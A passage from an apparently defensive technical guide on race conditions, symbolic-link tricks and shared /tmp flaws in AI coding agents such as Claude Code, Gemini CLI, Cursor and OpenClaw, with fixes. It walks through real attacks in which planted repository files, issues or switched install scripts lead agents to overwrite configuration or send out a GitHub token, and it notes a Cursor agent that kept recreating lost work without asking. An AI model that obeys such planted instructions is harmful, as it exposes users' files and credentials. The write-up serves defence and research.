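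Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) broke a later version of the repeated-check defence and concluded that programmers should use methods they can prove secure. A harness that checks a path a second time before writing has the same weakness, because an attacker can wait until after the last check to change what the path points to.

### Swapping a parent directory

Many programs protect themselves by opening files with the `O_NOFOLLOW` option, which makes the kernel refuse to open the file if the last component of the path is a symbolic link. This would stop the attack on `monday.log`, but not an intruder who replaces the directory it is in.

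Bishop and Dilger describe an attack of this kind on `passwd`, a program that changes passwords and runs as root. On some systems, users could tell it which password file to work on. The attacker gave `passwd` a path that went through a symbolic link to a directory and ended in `.rhosts`. On those systems, a `.rhosts` file in a user's home directory listed people who could log in to that account without a password. The attacker prepared a false `.rhosts` and switched the link back and forth, so that `passwd` used the same path to read from the attacker's directory and write into the victim's home directory. This installed the false `.rhosts` there, and the attacker could then log in as the victim.

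Bishop and Dilger give a rule for judging a whole path. Let *w* be true for a component if some untrusted user can change what it refers to during the gap. For a path with directories d1 to dn and a final file f,

```
w(d1/d2/.../dn/f) = w(d1) or w(d2) or ... or w(dn) or w(f)
```

A path is untrustworthy if an untrusted user can change any of its components. Testing a component on Unix means checking that its owner is trusted, that it is not world-writable, and that its group has no untrusted members if the group can write to it. If the path contains a symbolic link, the directories in the link's target need the same checks.

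In the original nightly setup, where the agent runs as root, only root can change `/var` and `/var/log`, but `shop` owns `/var/log/shop`, so every path below it fails the test, however strict the permissions on the log itself.

### A redirected write in Claude Code

Researchers at CodeAnt AI, a security company, found a parent-directory race in Claude Code on macOS. According to Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary*, Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox but makes its own edits from the harness, outside the sandbox. The sandboxed commands can write only inside the project and a few other permitted places, but the Edit tool can write anywhere the user can, so it relies on its own check of the path. In `acceptEdits` mode, the harness approves edits inside the project without asking the user.

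The tool worked in this order in version 2.1.217:

1. It resolved the path, following any links, and checked whether the result was inside the project.
2. It resolved the path again and compared the results.
3. It created any missing parent directories.
4. It wrote the new content to a temporary file.
5. It moved that file to the original path, which the kernel looked up again.

After the comparison in step 2, a sandboxed process could swap one of the project's directories for a symbolic link. The sandbox allowed this because both the directory and the link were inside the project. The process could detect that the last comparison was over when the new directories appeared in step 3. The Edit tool refused to follow a link in the last component of the path, but this link replaced a directory higher in the path.

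Jha also describes how a stranger could cause this. A developer opens a malicious repository and asks Claude Code to run the tests and fix any failures. The tests start the waiting process and then report that a file is missing from a specific path. Claude Code creates the file there.

CodeAnt compared the attack with four other cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| The Edit tool tries to change a file outside the project directly | The harness refuses |
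| The sandboxed process tries to write to that file directly | The operating system refuses |
| The Edit tool uses the same path, but nobody swaps the directory | The outside file stays the same |
| The process swaps the directory at the right moment | The Edit tool replaces the outside file, and the harness records no refusal |
| A development server is watching the replaced file | The server runs the attacker's code |

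The first three cases show that the harness and the sandbox each worked as intended, and that the swap changed the outcome. The overwrite and the development-server case both succeeded in three consecutive clean runs.

Three runs on one version of macOS don't give a success rate for other machines. CodeAnt also used a scripted substitute for the model, so the runs show that the harness has the fault but not how often a real model would create the file the test requires. But creating a missing test file is ordinary work for a coding agent, so Jha's scenario doesn't require an unusually obedient model.

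The attacker can change any file outside the project that the user could change. To run code, the attacker also needs something else, such as a development server that reloads changed files. Anthropic rated the fault 7.7 out of 10 under CVSS version 4. CodeAnt found the same order of steps in Claude Code's Write tool but didn't test an attack on it.

CodeAnt reported the race on 22 July 2026, and Anthropic confirmed it two days later and paid a bounty in August. When Jha published the account, Anthropic had not publicly confirmed a fix. It may have fixed the race since, as Claude Code had reached version 2.1.335 by 3 December, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Until Anthropic names a corrected version, it is safer for macOS users to assume that the race still exists. Jha advises them to approve each edit separately when they work on untrusted code. That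 lets a person notice an odd file name, but the swap can still happen after the approval.

An earlier fault in Claude Code involved the same two parts but did not require a race. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* explains that a sandboxed command could create a link leading out of the project, and the unsandboxed harness would later write through it without asking. Neither the command nor the harness could have made that write alone. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) scores the fault 10 out of 10 under CVSS version 3 and 7.7 under version 4. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.64. GitLab's advisory database lists another link-following fault, fixed in 2.1.7, and OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a sandbox escape through Git's separate working directories, fixed in 2.1.163.

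These faults resemble Hardy's compiler, with the harness as the confused deputy. A stranger's code in a sandbox and a harness with the user's full rights work on the same directories, and the stranger's code can rearrange those directories while the harness is using them. (OpenClaw has had race flaws too, which the section on sandboxes covers.)

### Approval prompts that show a link's name

An attacker doesn't need a race condition if the misleading link is there from the start and nobody checks where it leads. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) describes an attack on six coding agents that works this way. A malicious repository contains an instruction file for the agent, a settings file disguised as a video, and a harmlessly named symbolic link to the agent's own configuration.

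The instructions tell the agent to copy the video into a documentation folder with `cp`. The harness shows the user the command as written and asks for approval. After the user approves, `cp` opens the destination, the kernel follows the link to the agent's configuration file, and the false video overwrites that file. The new settings specify a program that the agent starts at its next launch, with the user's rights.

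All six agents also had their own file-writing tools, which Adversa AI says warned about sensitive paths such as configuration files. The shell command avoided these warnings because the harness checked only the command's text.

Adversa AI demonstrated the attack on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI, xAI's Grok Build and Codex CLI, but gave no success rates. The attack requires the user to trust the folder and approve the copy. Google and OpenAI rejected the report because the user approves the command. Cursor closed it as a duplicate of an earlier report about links. GitHub and xAI had not replied by late May 2026.

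The user's approval is a weak defence for the vendors. A person who approves a copy to `docs/` has agreed only to what the prompt displayed, and the prompt did not show where the `docs/` link led. Copilot CLI did warn about links that lead out of the project, but it displayed the link's name instead of its target, and it gave no warning if the target was inside the project.

Anthropic also rejected the report, because its bounty programme excludes links that bypass permission prompts, but it changed Claude Code soon afterwards. Adversa AI says that the prompt now shows the real destination, but in its own comparison of versions 2.1.128 and 2.1.129, the new prompt named the real file for the user's global configuration and not in two other cases. For the project's list of helper programs, it warned of a sensitive file but still displayed the link's path. For an SSH key outside the project,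 the only hint was a secondary option to allow permanent access to the `.ssh` directory.

Displaying the real destination would defeat SymJack but not the race that CodeAnt found, because someone can swap a directory while the user is reading the prompt. To prevent both, the harness has to keep hold of the destination it displayed until the write is finished.

Users can look for planted links before they start an agent in an unfamiliar repository. The command `git ls-files -s` lists every tracked file, and entries that begin with `120000` are symbolic links. Any link that leads to a settings file or out of the repository is worth investigating.

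### An install script that changes between downloads

Whoever runs the server behind a web address can also return different content each time the address is requested. Lavi (2026) used this against Cursor's agents in *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw*. Lavi works for Arnica, which sells security tools for software development.

When Lavi asked the agent to install a tool from a website, it downloaded the installation script, read it, examined the program the script would install, and judged it safe. Instead of running the copy it had read, the agent then ran the website's suggested command, which downloads the script again and passes it straight to Bash. Because this was the same client's second request within five minutes, Lavi's server returned a different script, which read secrets from the environment and sent part of a GitHub token to the researchers.

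An attacker who controls the server doesn't have to be quick, unlike one who attacks a file system. The server can send different content when the second request arrives, so the attack works equally well whether that request comes one second or one minute after the first.

Cursor classified the report as out of scope because the user had asked for software from an untrusted site. The agent refused to install anything in Lavi's early attempts, when the site looked less convincing. The successful test used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weaker model, Composer 1.5, ran the command without reading the script, so the attacker didn't need a second version of it.

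The agent should save the script once, then inspect and run that saved copy. It can also record the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its content, and check that it still matches before running the file. Neither method covers anything the script downloads later. Lavi's harmless version fetched a program and checked it against a hash from the same server, which could have supplied a different program with a matching hash.

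### How much a shorter gap helps

Researchers have paid little attention to these races in agents. Only 2 of the 39 papers covered in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) are mainly about them. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was an early attempt to measure the problem, and it tested ways to find and shorten the gaps between check and use.

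The study used tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for office assistants that handle bank payments, messages, travel bookings, email and calendars. It included only the 66 tasks that required at least two tool calls. Of these, 56 were labelled by hand as vulnerable because an early call read something and a later call relied on it not having changed. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. None of the tasks involved a shell, so the results don't show how often agents that run commands have this vulnerability.

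Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences. The simplest rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

Another defence used GPT-4o to read the tool descriptions and mark every pair of tools that could form a check and a use. A monitor then watched for those pairs while the agent worked. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's model solutions but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The tool descriptions didn't include what the user wanted, which the human labellers had taken into account.

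The last defence combined each marked pair of tools into one, so the agent no longer called the model between the check and the use. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average time between the two from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which make up 83% of the tasks. It may count only the cases that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight, or 12% of the 66 tasks. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

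Other processes keep running during the 0.07 seconds that remain between the check and the use, although Lilienthal and Hong describe the joined tools as atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen in between. Suppose an attacker's process receives a signal when the check is over, as in the attacks by CodeAnt and by Borisov and colleagues, and takes 1 millisecond to make the swap. The attack should succeed with either gap, because 1.70 seconds is 1,700 times as long as the swap takes and 0.07 seconds is still 70 times as long.

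Even a gap of less than a millisecond between the check and the use might not be short enough to prevent an attack. In Dean and Hu's test program, only a few instructions separated the two calls, and the attacker still won 12% of the races on two processors. An attacker may also be able to lengthen the gap, as Borisov and colleagues did with nested directories.

The shorter gap helps against changes made at random times. If a colleague edits a file once during the day, the chance that the edit falls in the gap is proportional to the gap's length, so the joined tools make that chance about 24 times smaller. They are a reasonable precaution against accidents, but they don't stop an attacker who is waiting for the gap.

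### Keeping hold of the checked file

A program can avoid the race by looking up each directory once and keeping it open. Jha recommends the following approach for Claude Code, and it suits any program that works in directories other people can change:

1. Open a starting directory that no untrusted user can replace, and keep its descriptor.
2. Open the next directory by name, relative to that descriptor, and refuse symbolic links. The system call `openat` does this. Repeat the step for each directory on the way.
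3. Create any missing directories relative to the last open descriptor.
4. Open the file relative to its directory's descriptor, again refusing links.
5. Check the open file through its own descriptor. The call `fstat` reports the file's type, its owner, and the device and inode numbers that together identify it.
6. Read or write through the descriptor. For operations that need a name, such as renaming, use calls that work relative to the open directory.

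If an attacker replaces a directory with a link after the program has opened it, the program's descriptor still refers to the original directory. Dean and Hu's proof doesn't rule out this defense, because it assumes that the program can check only a path. A harness mostly has to check whether a file is inside a certain directory, and opening each directory on the way to the file without following links already establishes that.

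Linux also has `openat2`, which can do the whole walk in one call. One of its settings blocks symbolic links anywhere in the path, and another blocks any path that leaves the starting directory. A harness that also runs on macOS needs a different method there, such as the step-by-step walk.

The Linux Documentation Project similarly advises opening a file before changing its owner or permissions, then using `fchown` or `fchmod`, which take a file descriptor, instead of `chown` or `chmod`, which take a name.

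Descriptors leave some problems unsolved. `O_NOFOLLOW` doesn't reject hard links, which are additional directory entries for the same file. Many Linux systems stop users from making hard links to files they neither own nor can write to, and a program can also refuse files that have more than one link. A descriptor keeps the program on the same file, but another process may still change its contents after the check.

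Linux deletes a directory entry by name and has no call that deletes the file behind a descriptor, so an attacker can still swap the last component of the path just before the deletion. If the program works relative to an open directory, the worst outcome is that it removes a different entry from that directory. If the entry is a symbolic link, only the link is removed.

### Why a shell command can seldom do this

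A gate could open and check a directory before it lets a shell command run, but `rm` and `cp` take path names and look them up again. They have no option for accepting a directory that another process has already opened, so they can't use the gate's lookup.

GNU `find` is a partial exception. Its `-delete` action removes each file relative to a directory that `find` has open, and `-execdir` runs a command from the directory that contains the file. The `tidy-shop-logs` script uses both. `gzip` looks up the file's name again, but by default it skips symbolic links. The script also runs as `shop`, so an intruder would gain very little from a successful swap.

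A shell can imitate an open descriptor with its current directory, which stays the same even if someone later swaps the name that led there. Since `cd` follows links, the command has to confirm where it arrived before it does anything else:

```
cd /var/log/shop/old &&
  [ "$(pwd -P)" = /var/log/shop/old ] &&
  rm -- ./monday.log
```

`pwd -P` prints the real location with all links resolved. If `old` was a link to `/etc`, the comparison fails and `rm` doesn't run. Few people would write this every time, and an agent can't be relied on to either. The command also contains a substitution and several parts, so the strict gate recommended earlier would hold it for approval.

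A small dedicated tool can do the check and the use in one process. This version of `read_log` no longer starts `cat`:

```
import os, re, stat

def read_log(name):
    if not re.fullmatch(r'[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9._-]*\.log', name):
        raise ValueError('not a log name')
    folder = os.open('/var/log/shop',
                     os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY | os.O_NOFOLLOW)
    try:
        fd = os.open(name, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW | os.O_NONBLOCK,
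                     dir_fd=folder)
    finally:
        os.close(folder)
    try:
        info = os.fstat(fd)
        if not stat.S_ISREG(info.st_mode) or info.st_nlink != 1:
            raise ValueError('not an ordinary log file')
        with open(fd, 'rb', closefd=False) as log:
            return log.read()
    finally:
        os.close(fd)
```

The function opens the log directory and then opens the log relative to it, refusing a link in either place. It then checks through the descriptor that it has an ordinary file with only one name, and reads from that same descriptor. `O_NONBLOCK` keeps the function from hanging if an intruder replaces the log with a named pipe, a special file that makes a reader wait until another program writes to it. (A later section explains how to test such a tool while another process keeps swapping the files.)

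The function opens `/var/log/shop` in one step, which is safe only if no untrusted account can change `/var` or `/var/log`. On some systems the logging service's group can write to `/var/log`, so the administrator should check with `namei -l /var/log/shop`. If an untrusted account can write to either directory, the function has to start at the root directory and open each component of the path in turn.

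The company could also prevent the swap by having the web shop send its messages to the system's logging service, which can write them to a directory that `shop` can't change. An intruder could still put misleading text into the logs but couldn't replace a log or its directory with a link. The clean-up script would then have to run under an account that can delete files there.

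## Using shared temporary directories

An intruder who controls the `shop` account can interfere with paths under `/var/log/shop` because `shop` owns that directory. Any local user can attempt a similar attack in `/tmp`, where Linux programs keep short-lived files, because every account on the machine can create files there. Agents often use `/tmp` for helper scripts, intermediate results and notes.

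The command `ls -ld /tmp` shows the directory's permissions as `drwxrwxrwt`, where the final `t` is the sticky bit. In a sticky directory, only a file's owner, the directory's owner or root can delete or rename the file. The bit does not stop someone from taking a name that another program will need later. It also does not apply inside subdirectories. Whoever creates `/tmp/work` owns it and can delete or rename anything directly inside it, including files that belong to root.

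systemd's *Using /tmp/ and /var/tmp/ Safely*, a guide from the project whose software starts services on most Linux systems, warns programs not to use guessable names in either directory. `/tmp` is usually held in memory and emptied at each restart, while `/var/tmp` keeps its files. By default, systemd also deletes anything in `/tmp` that nobody has read or changed for 10 days, and anything in `/var/tmp` after 30. A directory that root created safely can therefore disappear, and any user can then create another with the same name.

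Shared temporary directories are especially dangerous for an agent running as root. Root can write into another user's directory without a permission error, so the agent gets no warning that the directory belongs to someone else.

### Four ways a temporary file can go wrong

The simplest problem is a predictable file name. If a root process always writes to `/tmp/report.txt`, an attacker can first create a file there, or a symbolic link to a file that root can change. The attacker doesn't have to win a race, because they can create the link days in advance.

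An attacker who creates a directory in advance controls every name inside it. Many programs accept an existing directory without checking its owner. `mkdir -p`, for instance, reports success if the directory already exists.

Shared temporary directories can also cause trouble without an attacker. In *Recent update's sandbox feature breaks cursor on multi-user machines*, a Cursor user reported that the agent kept a cache at `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache`. The first person to use Cursor on a machine owned that directory, and everyone else got "permission denied". The model then kept trying to set up the sandbox, which it had no permission to do. DESY's *Codex VS Code Extension on Maxwell Cluster* (2026), a support ticket from a German physics laboratory, describes a similar failure with `/tmp/codex-ipc`. An agent with `sudo` might repair such a directory by making it writable for everyone, which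 would let any user tamper with its contents.

Files that other users can read are a separate problem. A process's umask removes permissions from the files the process creates. The common value, 022, stops other users from changing new files but not from reading them.

An agent may trust content that someone else planted. It might delete the files named in a planted list or run a script it mistakes for its own. Planted text can be dangerous even if no program executes it, because the model may follow instructions it reads in a notes file.

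Anthropic's TypeScript kit for building agents had a fault that allowed such planting, though not specifically in `/tmp`. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41686*, its memory tool relied on the umask to protect the files it saved between sessions. Other users could read these files under an ordinary umask, and under the looser umask in many Docker images they could also rewrite them and so influence what the model did later. The fault affected versions from 0.79.0 up to, but not including, 0.91.1.

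### The fixed path in Claude Code's /copy command

Claude Code's `/copy` command had two of these faults, a guessable path and a file that other users could read. From version 2.1.59 until the fix in 2.1.128, it wrote the model's response to `/tmp/claude/response.md` for every user. MITRE's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) lists the file's permissions as 0644 and the directory's as 0755, so any local user could read the response.

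If Claude Code created the directory, other users could read the saved response, including any password or key in it. An attacker who created the directory first could place a symbolic link named `response.md` inside it. When a privileged user then ran `/copy`, Claude Code followed the link and wrote the response over the linked file.

The attacker needed an ordinary account on the same machine and had to wait for a privileged user to run the command. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation when MITRE published the record on 29 June 2026.

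The severity scores range from 4.4 to 6.8. The official record and NVD rate the damage identically but use different versions of CVSS. *CVE-2026-46406*, by the Linux vendor Red Hat, uses the same CVSS version as NVD and differs only in how it rates the damage.

| Assessment | Score | Loss of secrecy | Unauthorised changes | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official record, CVSS version 4 | 4.4 | Low | Low | High |
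| NVD, CVSS version 3.1 | 6.1 | Low | Low | High |
| Red Hat, CVSS version 3.1 | 6.8 | High | High | Low |

Red Hat rates the confidentiality impact as high because responses can contain keys and passwords. It also argues that the link could point to a file that controls access, such as `authorized_keys`, which lists the SSH keys accepted for logging in to an account. An attacker could then gain the privileged user's rights.

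That second argument depends on the content of the response, because the attacker chooses the file but the model writes the text. An ordinary answer written over `/etc/passwd` would stop people from logging in, which fits the official record's emphasis on loss of service. To gain access through `authorized_keys`, the attacker would need their key to appear on its own line in the response. Prompt injection might achieve this, for example through a log entry that instructs the model to quote the key. The SSH server skips lines it can't interpret, so the rest of the answer wouldn't stop the key from working. Neither record describes such an attack, but Red Hat's higher score seems more realistic for an agent that reads text written by strangers.

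The corrected version uses random file names, separates users and protects against links. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) says that users with automatic updates had already received it when the advisory appeared. Copies inside other products may take longer to be updated. For example, Red Hat's OpenShift Lightspeed included version 2.1.123, and Red Hat lists the product's fix as deferred. Anyone who can't update can avoid `/copy` on machines with untrusted local users.

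### Why protected_symlinks would not have helped

Linux has a setting, `fs.protected_symlinks`, designed to stop attacks through links in directories such as `/tmp`. With the setting on, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for /proc/sys/fs/*, the kernel follows a symbolic link only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The link is outside any sticky directory that everyone can write to.
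- The link belongs to the user whose process is following it.
- The link and the directory that contains it have the same owner.

Suppose Claude Code had written to `/tmp/response.md` and the attacker had put the link there. `/tmp` is sticky and writable by everyone. The link would belong to the attacker, while both the process and `/tmp` belonged to root. None of the conditions for following a link would hold, so the kernel would refuse to follow it. Root normally overrides permission checks, but according to a comment in kernel developer Kees Cook's proposed patch, this check ignores that power so that it protects privileged processes.

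In the actual flaw, the link was in `/tmp/claude`, which the attacker owned. That directory had permissions 0755, so it was neither sticky nor writable by everyone. The link therefore met the first condition, and the kernel followed it. The setting checks only the directory that contains the link, so it didn't matter that `/tmp` is sticky.

The protection wouldn't have applied even if the attacker had given `/tmp/claude` the same permissions as `/tmp`. The attacker owned both the link and its directory, so the link would still have met the third condition.

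A related setting, `fs.protected_regular`, covers ordinary files that an attacker creates in advance. It stops a process from opening such a file in `/tmp` if the process asks the kernel to create the file when missing, as programs usually do when writing output. It also applies only in sticky directories, so it doesn't protect files in an attacker's ordinary subdirectory.

Both settings are still worth having because they block simpler attacks directly in `/tmp`. The kernel leaves `protected_symlinks` off by default, according to Arch Linux's */proc/sys/fs/* manual page, but many distributions turn it on. An administrator can check both settings with `sysctl fs.protected_symlinks fs.protected_regular`. A value of 0 means off.

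### OpenClaw's readable transcripts

CVE-2026-33572 in OpenClaw was a simpler fault, because an attacker only had to read a file. OpenClaw records each session in a transcript that includes the output of the agent's tools. If the agent prints a configuration file that contains a password, the password ends up in the transcript.

GCVE's *GHSA-VR7J-G7JV-H5MP* (2026) explains that OpenClaw didn't restrict new transcripts to their owner. Whether other users could read them depended on the umask and the surrounding system. The transcripts were already in OpenClaw's own session directory, which shows that moving files out of `/tmp` doesn't protect them if their permissions are too broad. Since version 2026.2.17, OpenClaw has created transcripts with 0600 permissions, and its security audit can correct older ones.

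VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.17* rates the fault 6.8 under CVSS version 4, compared with 4.4 for the flaw in `/copy`. Unlike the `/copy` flaw, this one didn't require the victim to run a particular command after the attacker had prepared a trap. VulnCheck also rated the loss of confidentiality as high, whereas the official record for `/copy` rated it as low, although both files could contain credentials. An administrator comparing the two faults should therefore look at the reasons for the scores as well as the scores.

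### A helper script that root runs

A temporary script is more dangerous than a saved response because the agent executes it. Suppose the company has given the original nightly agent, which runs as root, a file-writing tool and added `sh` to its allowlist. The agent decides to do its date arithmetic in a script, writes `/tmp/logjob/cleanup.sh` in one step and runs it in the next. An intruder who controls `shop` can attack it as follows:

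1. The intruder sees the directory name during an earlier run, since any user can list `/tmp`.
2. After the agent deletes the directory or the server restarts, the intruder creates `/tmp/logjob`.
3. The agent's file-writing tool finds that the directory exists and writes the script into it as root.
4. The intruder can't edit root's script but, as the directory's owner, can rename it and put another script in its place.
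5. The agent runs `sh /tmp/logjob/cleanup.sh`, which executes the intruder's script as root.

The intruder can replace the script after the agent writes it and before the agent runs it, a gap that lasts at least as long as a model request. The gate doesn't prevent this because it checks only the script's path. An agent that deletes the script afterward makes the attack easier, because the intruder can then create a file with the same name before the next night's run.

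If the agent writes directly to `/tmp/cleanup.sh` instead, the result depends on who creates the file first. If root creates it, the sticky bit stops the intruder from replacing it. If the intruder creates it and `protected_regular` is off, root may write the script into a file the intruder still owns and can edit. If `protected_regular` is on, the write normally fails, but the agent might then run the existing file anyway, assuming it is left over from the previous night.

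The company has already removed the need for this script, because the agent can run `tidy-shop-logs` without creating any code. If an agent has to write scripts, it should keep them in a directory that no other account can change.

### Scratch files shared by parallel agents

Two agents that run under the same account can interfere with each other even if every directory is private to that account, because the sticky bit and file permissions do not separate sessions of the same user. If both agents write to `/tmp/results.json`, the later write can replace the earlier one without an error. Each agent can also read the other's notes.

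There seems to be no public report of parallel agents overwriting or reading each other's scratch files in `/tmp`. The closest published case involves project files. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a Cursor user reported that several subagents sharing the main agent's work overwrote files in the same project directory. The agent kept recreating lost work instead of stopping to ask. Lost scratch files might attract less attention, since people rarely check them.

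Anthropic recommends giving each parallel session its own Git worktree, a directory with its own copy of the project's files. This prevents edits to the project from colliding, but the sessions still share `/tmp`.

Claude Code also gives each session a separate scratch directory. On Linux its path has the form `/tmp/claude-<uid>/<project>/<session-id>/scratchpad/`, according to Anthropic, and the agent can write there without asking. The session ID keeps parallel sessions apart. The user ID prevents accidental collisions between users, but it isn't secret, and root's is always 0. If another user creates `/tmp/claude-0` first, root's safety depends on Claude Code checking who owns it. On a shared server, `ls -ld /tmp/claude-0` shows the owner. (The next section covers scheduled runs that overlap.)

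### What each remedy covers

The table shows how far the usual remedies protect an agent against other accounts.

| Remedy | Guessed name | Directory created in advance | File others can read | Planted content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mkstemp` | Yes | No, if an attacker owns the parent directory | Yes | Yes, if the parent directory is safe |
| `mktemp -d` in `/tmp` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| umask 077 | No | No | Yes, for new files | Only against edits to new files |
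| New private directory for each run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| systemd's `PrivateTmp` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The standard function `mkstemp` chooses a random file name and creates the file only if nothing with that name exists. If an attacker has already planted a symbolic link with that name, the attempt fails and `mkstemp` tries another. The kernel checks the name and creates the file in one system call, so an attacker can't act between the two steps. Current versions give only the owner access to the file and return an open descriptor.

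The shell command `mktemp` creates a file in much the same way, and `mktemp -d` creates a directory with permissions 0700. The directory is more useful to an agent that needs several files, because other ordinary users can't reach the files inside, even if those files have loose permissions.

A umask of 077 denies other users all access to new files and directories. It would have protected OpenClaw's transcripts. It would also have protected the response from `/copy`, unless Claude Code changed the file's permissions after creating it. It doesn't change the permissions of an existing file, so it doesn't help if an attacker created the file first.

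In a harness that starts a new shell for each tool call, an agent can't keep the path from `mktemp` in a variable, so the model has to copy it from the earlier output. It is more reliable to create the directory before the agent starts. For the nightly job, cron can run a short script under the `logagent` account:

```
#!/bin/sh
umask 077
TMPDIR=$(mktemp -d /tmp/logagent.XXXXXXXXXX) || exit 1
export TMPDIR
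trap 'rm -rf -- "${TMPDIR:?}"' EXIT
/opt/agent/bin/agent
```

Many programs use the directory named in `TMPDIR` for their temporary files. The script creates a new directory for each run, which keeps parallel runs separate, and deletes it when the agent finishes. A privileged service can instead use a directory under `/run`, where ordinary users normally can't create files or links. systemd's automatic clean-up of `/tmp` doesn't cover that directory, so the service has to delete its own files.

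The script doesn't stop the model from using a path such as `/tmp/cleanup.sh`, and the model may do so even if the administrator tells it to use `TMPDIR`. `PrivateTmp` handles this case because it gives the agent and every command it starts a private `/tmp`.

Before systemd starts a service with the `PrivateTmp` option, it creates a private directory, gives the service its own view of the file system (called a namespace), and mounts the directory over `/tmp` within that view (Red Hat, 2014). An agent running as such a service can write to `/tmp/cleanup.sh` as usual, but an intruder who creates a file with that name in the server's ordinary `/tmp` creates a different file.

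In an early version of PrivateTmp, other users could reach a service's private directory from outside the service. Jędrzejewski-Szmek's *Make PrivateTmp dirs also inaccessible from the outside* prevented this by putting that directory inside one that unprivileged users can't enter.

If the company runs the nightly agent as a systemd service, the relevant settings are short:

```
[Service]
Type=oneshot
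User=logagent
UMask=0077
PrivateTmp=yes
ExecStart=/opt/agent/bin/agent
```

systemd replaces `/var/tmp` as well and deletes both private directories when the service stops, so a script or note from one night can't mislead the agent on the next. Anything the company wants to keep, such as the error summary, has to go elsewhere. Other services can no longer pass files to the agent through `/tmp`.

systemd recommends the option but advises programs not to rely on it alone, because some containers don't allow the namespaces it needs. Several agents inside one service also share the same private `/tmp`, so each still needs its own directory.

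`PrivateTmp` applies only to services, so it doesn't protect the likely victim of the `/copy` flaw, an administrator who runs Claude Code as root from a terminal. Claude World (2026), a third-party site, reports that Claude Code has let users move its temporary files with the `CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR` variable since version 2.1.5. The variable probably wouldn't have helped with `/copy`, because that command wrote to a path fixed in the code. Running the agent from an unprivileged account would have kept it from overwriting root's files, though other users could still have read the response.

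## Running the agent on a schedule, without a person present

When an agent runs on a schedule, nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, so the harness has to decide whether to allow each doubtful command. If it refuses, the job may stop halfway because the agent needed something the administrator hadn't foreseen. If it allows the command, the agent runs it without the human review it was supposed to get.

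When no person is present, some harnesses allow commands that would normally need approval. Li traced two of the 17 root causes in *ParseGap* to permissive defaults in headless mode. Gemini CLI's `--yolo` option approves every tool call in advance, and people use it in automated jobs because a job that waits for approval never finishes.

### How a scheduled run differs from a test at the terminal

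Administrators usually try an agent by hand before they schedule it, but the trial can succeed because of conditions that don't hold during a scheduled run. The table gives the usual defaults for cron, systemd timers (which start services at set times) and GitHub Actions (GitHub's service for automated jobs).

| | Cron on Debian | systemd timer | GitHub Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting directory | The account's home | The root directory | The project's files, once a step has downloaded them |
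| `PATH` | `/usr/bin:/bin` | systemd's own list | The machine's list, which earlier steps can extend |
| Who decides when it starts | The clock | The clock | Often anyone who can post to the project |
| If the last run is still going | Starts another | Leaves the first one running | Starts another, unless the workflow forbids it |

A command that worked in the trial can fail or act on different files when cron runs it. If an administrator installed a helper program in `/usr/local/bin`, cron's short `PATH` doesn't include it, and the agent may improvise a substitute. A relative path such as `old/*.log` refers to files under the directory where the job started, which may not be the directory used in the trial.

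Credentials are also more exposed. A person can type a password at the start of a session, but a scheduled job needs credentials that work without anyone there. They usually stay on the machine between runs, where an intruder can look for them at any time.

An intruder who controls the `shop` account can watch the list of running processes for a few nights to learn when the agent starts, then plant a log line or prepare a directory swap shortly beforehand. A random delay doesn't help much, because the intruder's program can wait for the agent to appear in the list.

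A slow run can also overlap the next one. This is unlikely with a nightly job but quite possible with an hourly one, especially if the model provider is slow or an outsider floods the logs. One agent may then compress or delete files that the other has just listed.

### Gemini CLI's trust in the folder

Build pipelines are the best-studied setting for agents that run unattended. A build pipeline is a set of jobs that run automatically in response to events in a software project, such as a programmer submitting new code. Some projects have an agent read and label each new issue (a public bug report or request). Almost anyone can open an issue on a public project, so an outsider can choose when the agent runs and what it reads.

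Google ran Gemini CLI unattended in its own projects. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which carries Google's advisory of 24 April, describes two faults in versions before 0.39.1. In headless mode, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it worked in and loaded settings and environment variables from it. A stranger who submitted code for review could include a file of variables that made Gemini CLI run a command without involving the model. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), that command ran on the host before the sandbox started.

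The other fault was that `--yolo` switched off the allowlist. Even if an administrator permitted only `echo`, Gemini CLI would run any command the model proposed. The CVE record covers only the file of variables, not the allowlist.

Google's fix made headless mode, like interactive mode, load a folder's settings only after someone has marked the folder as trusted. The fix also enforced the allowlist under `--yolo`. In a pipeline, operators mark the folder as trusted by setting an environment variable. According to the advisory, they should set it even if their input is untrusted, but in that case they should harden the workflow first. The operator now decides whether to trust the folder, and can easily set the variable just to get a broken pipeline working again.

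### From a public issue to Google's source code

Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security reported the two faults. Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, shows how far an outsider could get with the unenforced allowlist:

1. The attacker opens an issue that contains instructions, and the labelling agent reads it.
2. Google had kept the job's GitHub token out of the agent's environment, but an earlier step had saved the token in `.git/config`. The agent sends that file to the attacker's server.
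3. The agent then waits for five minutes, because the token works only while the job is running.
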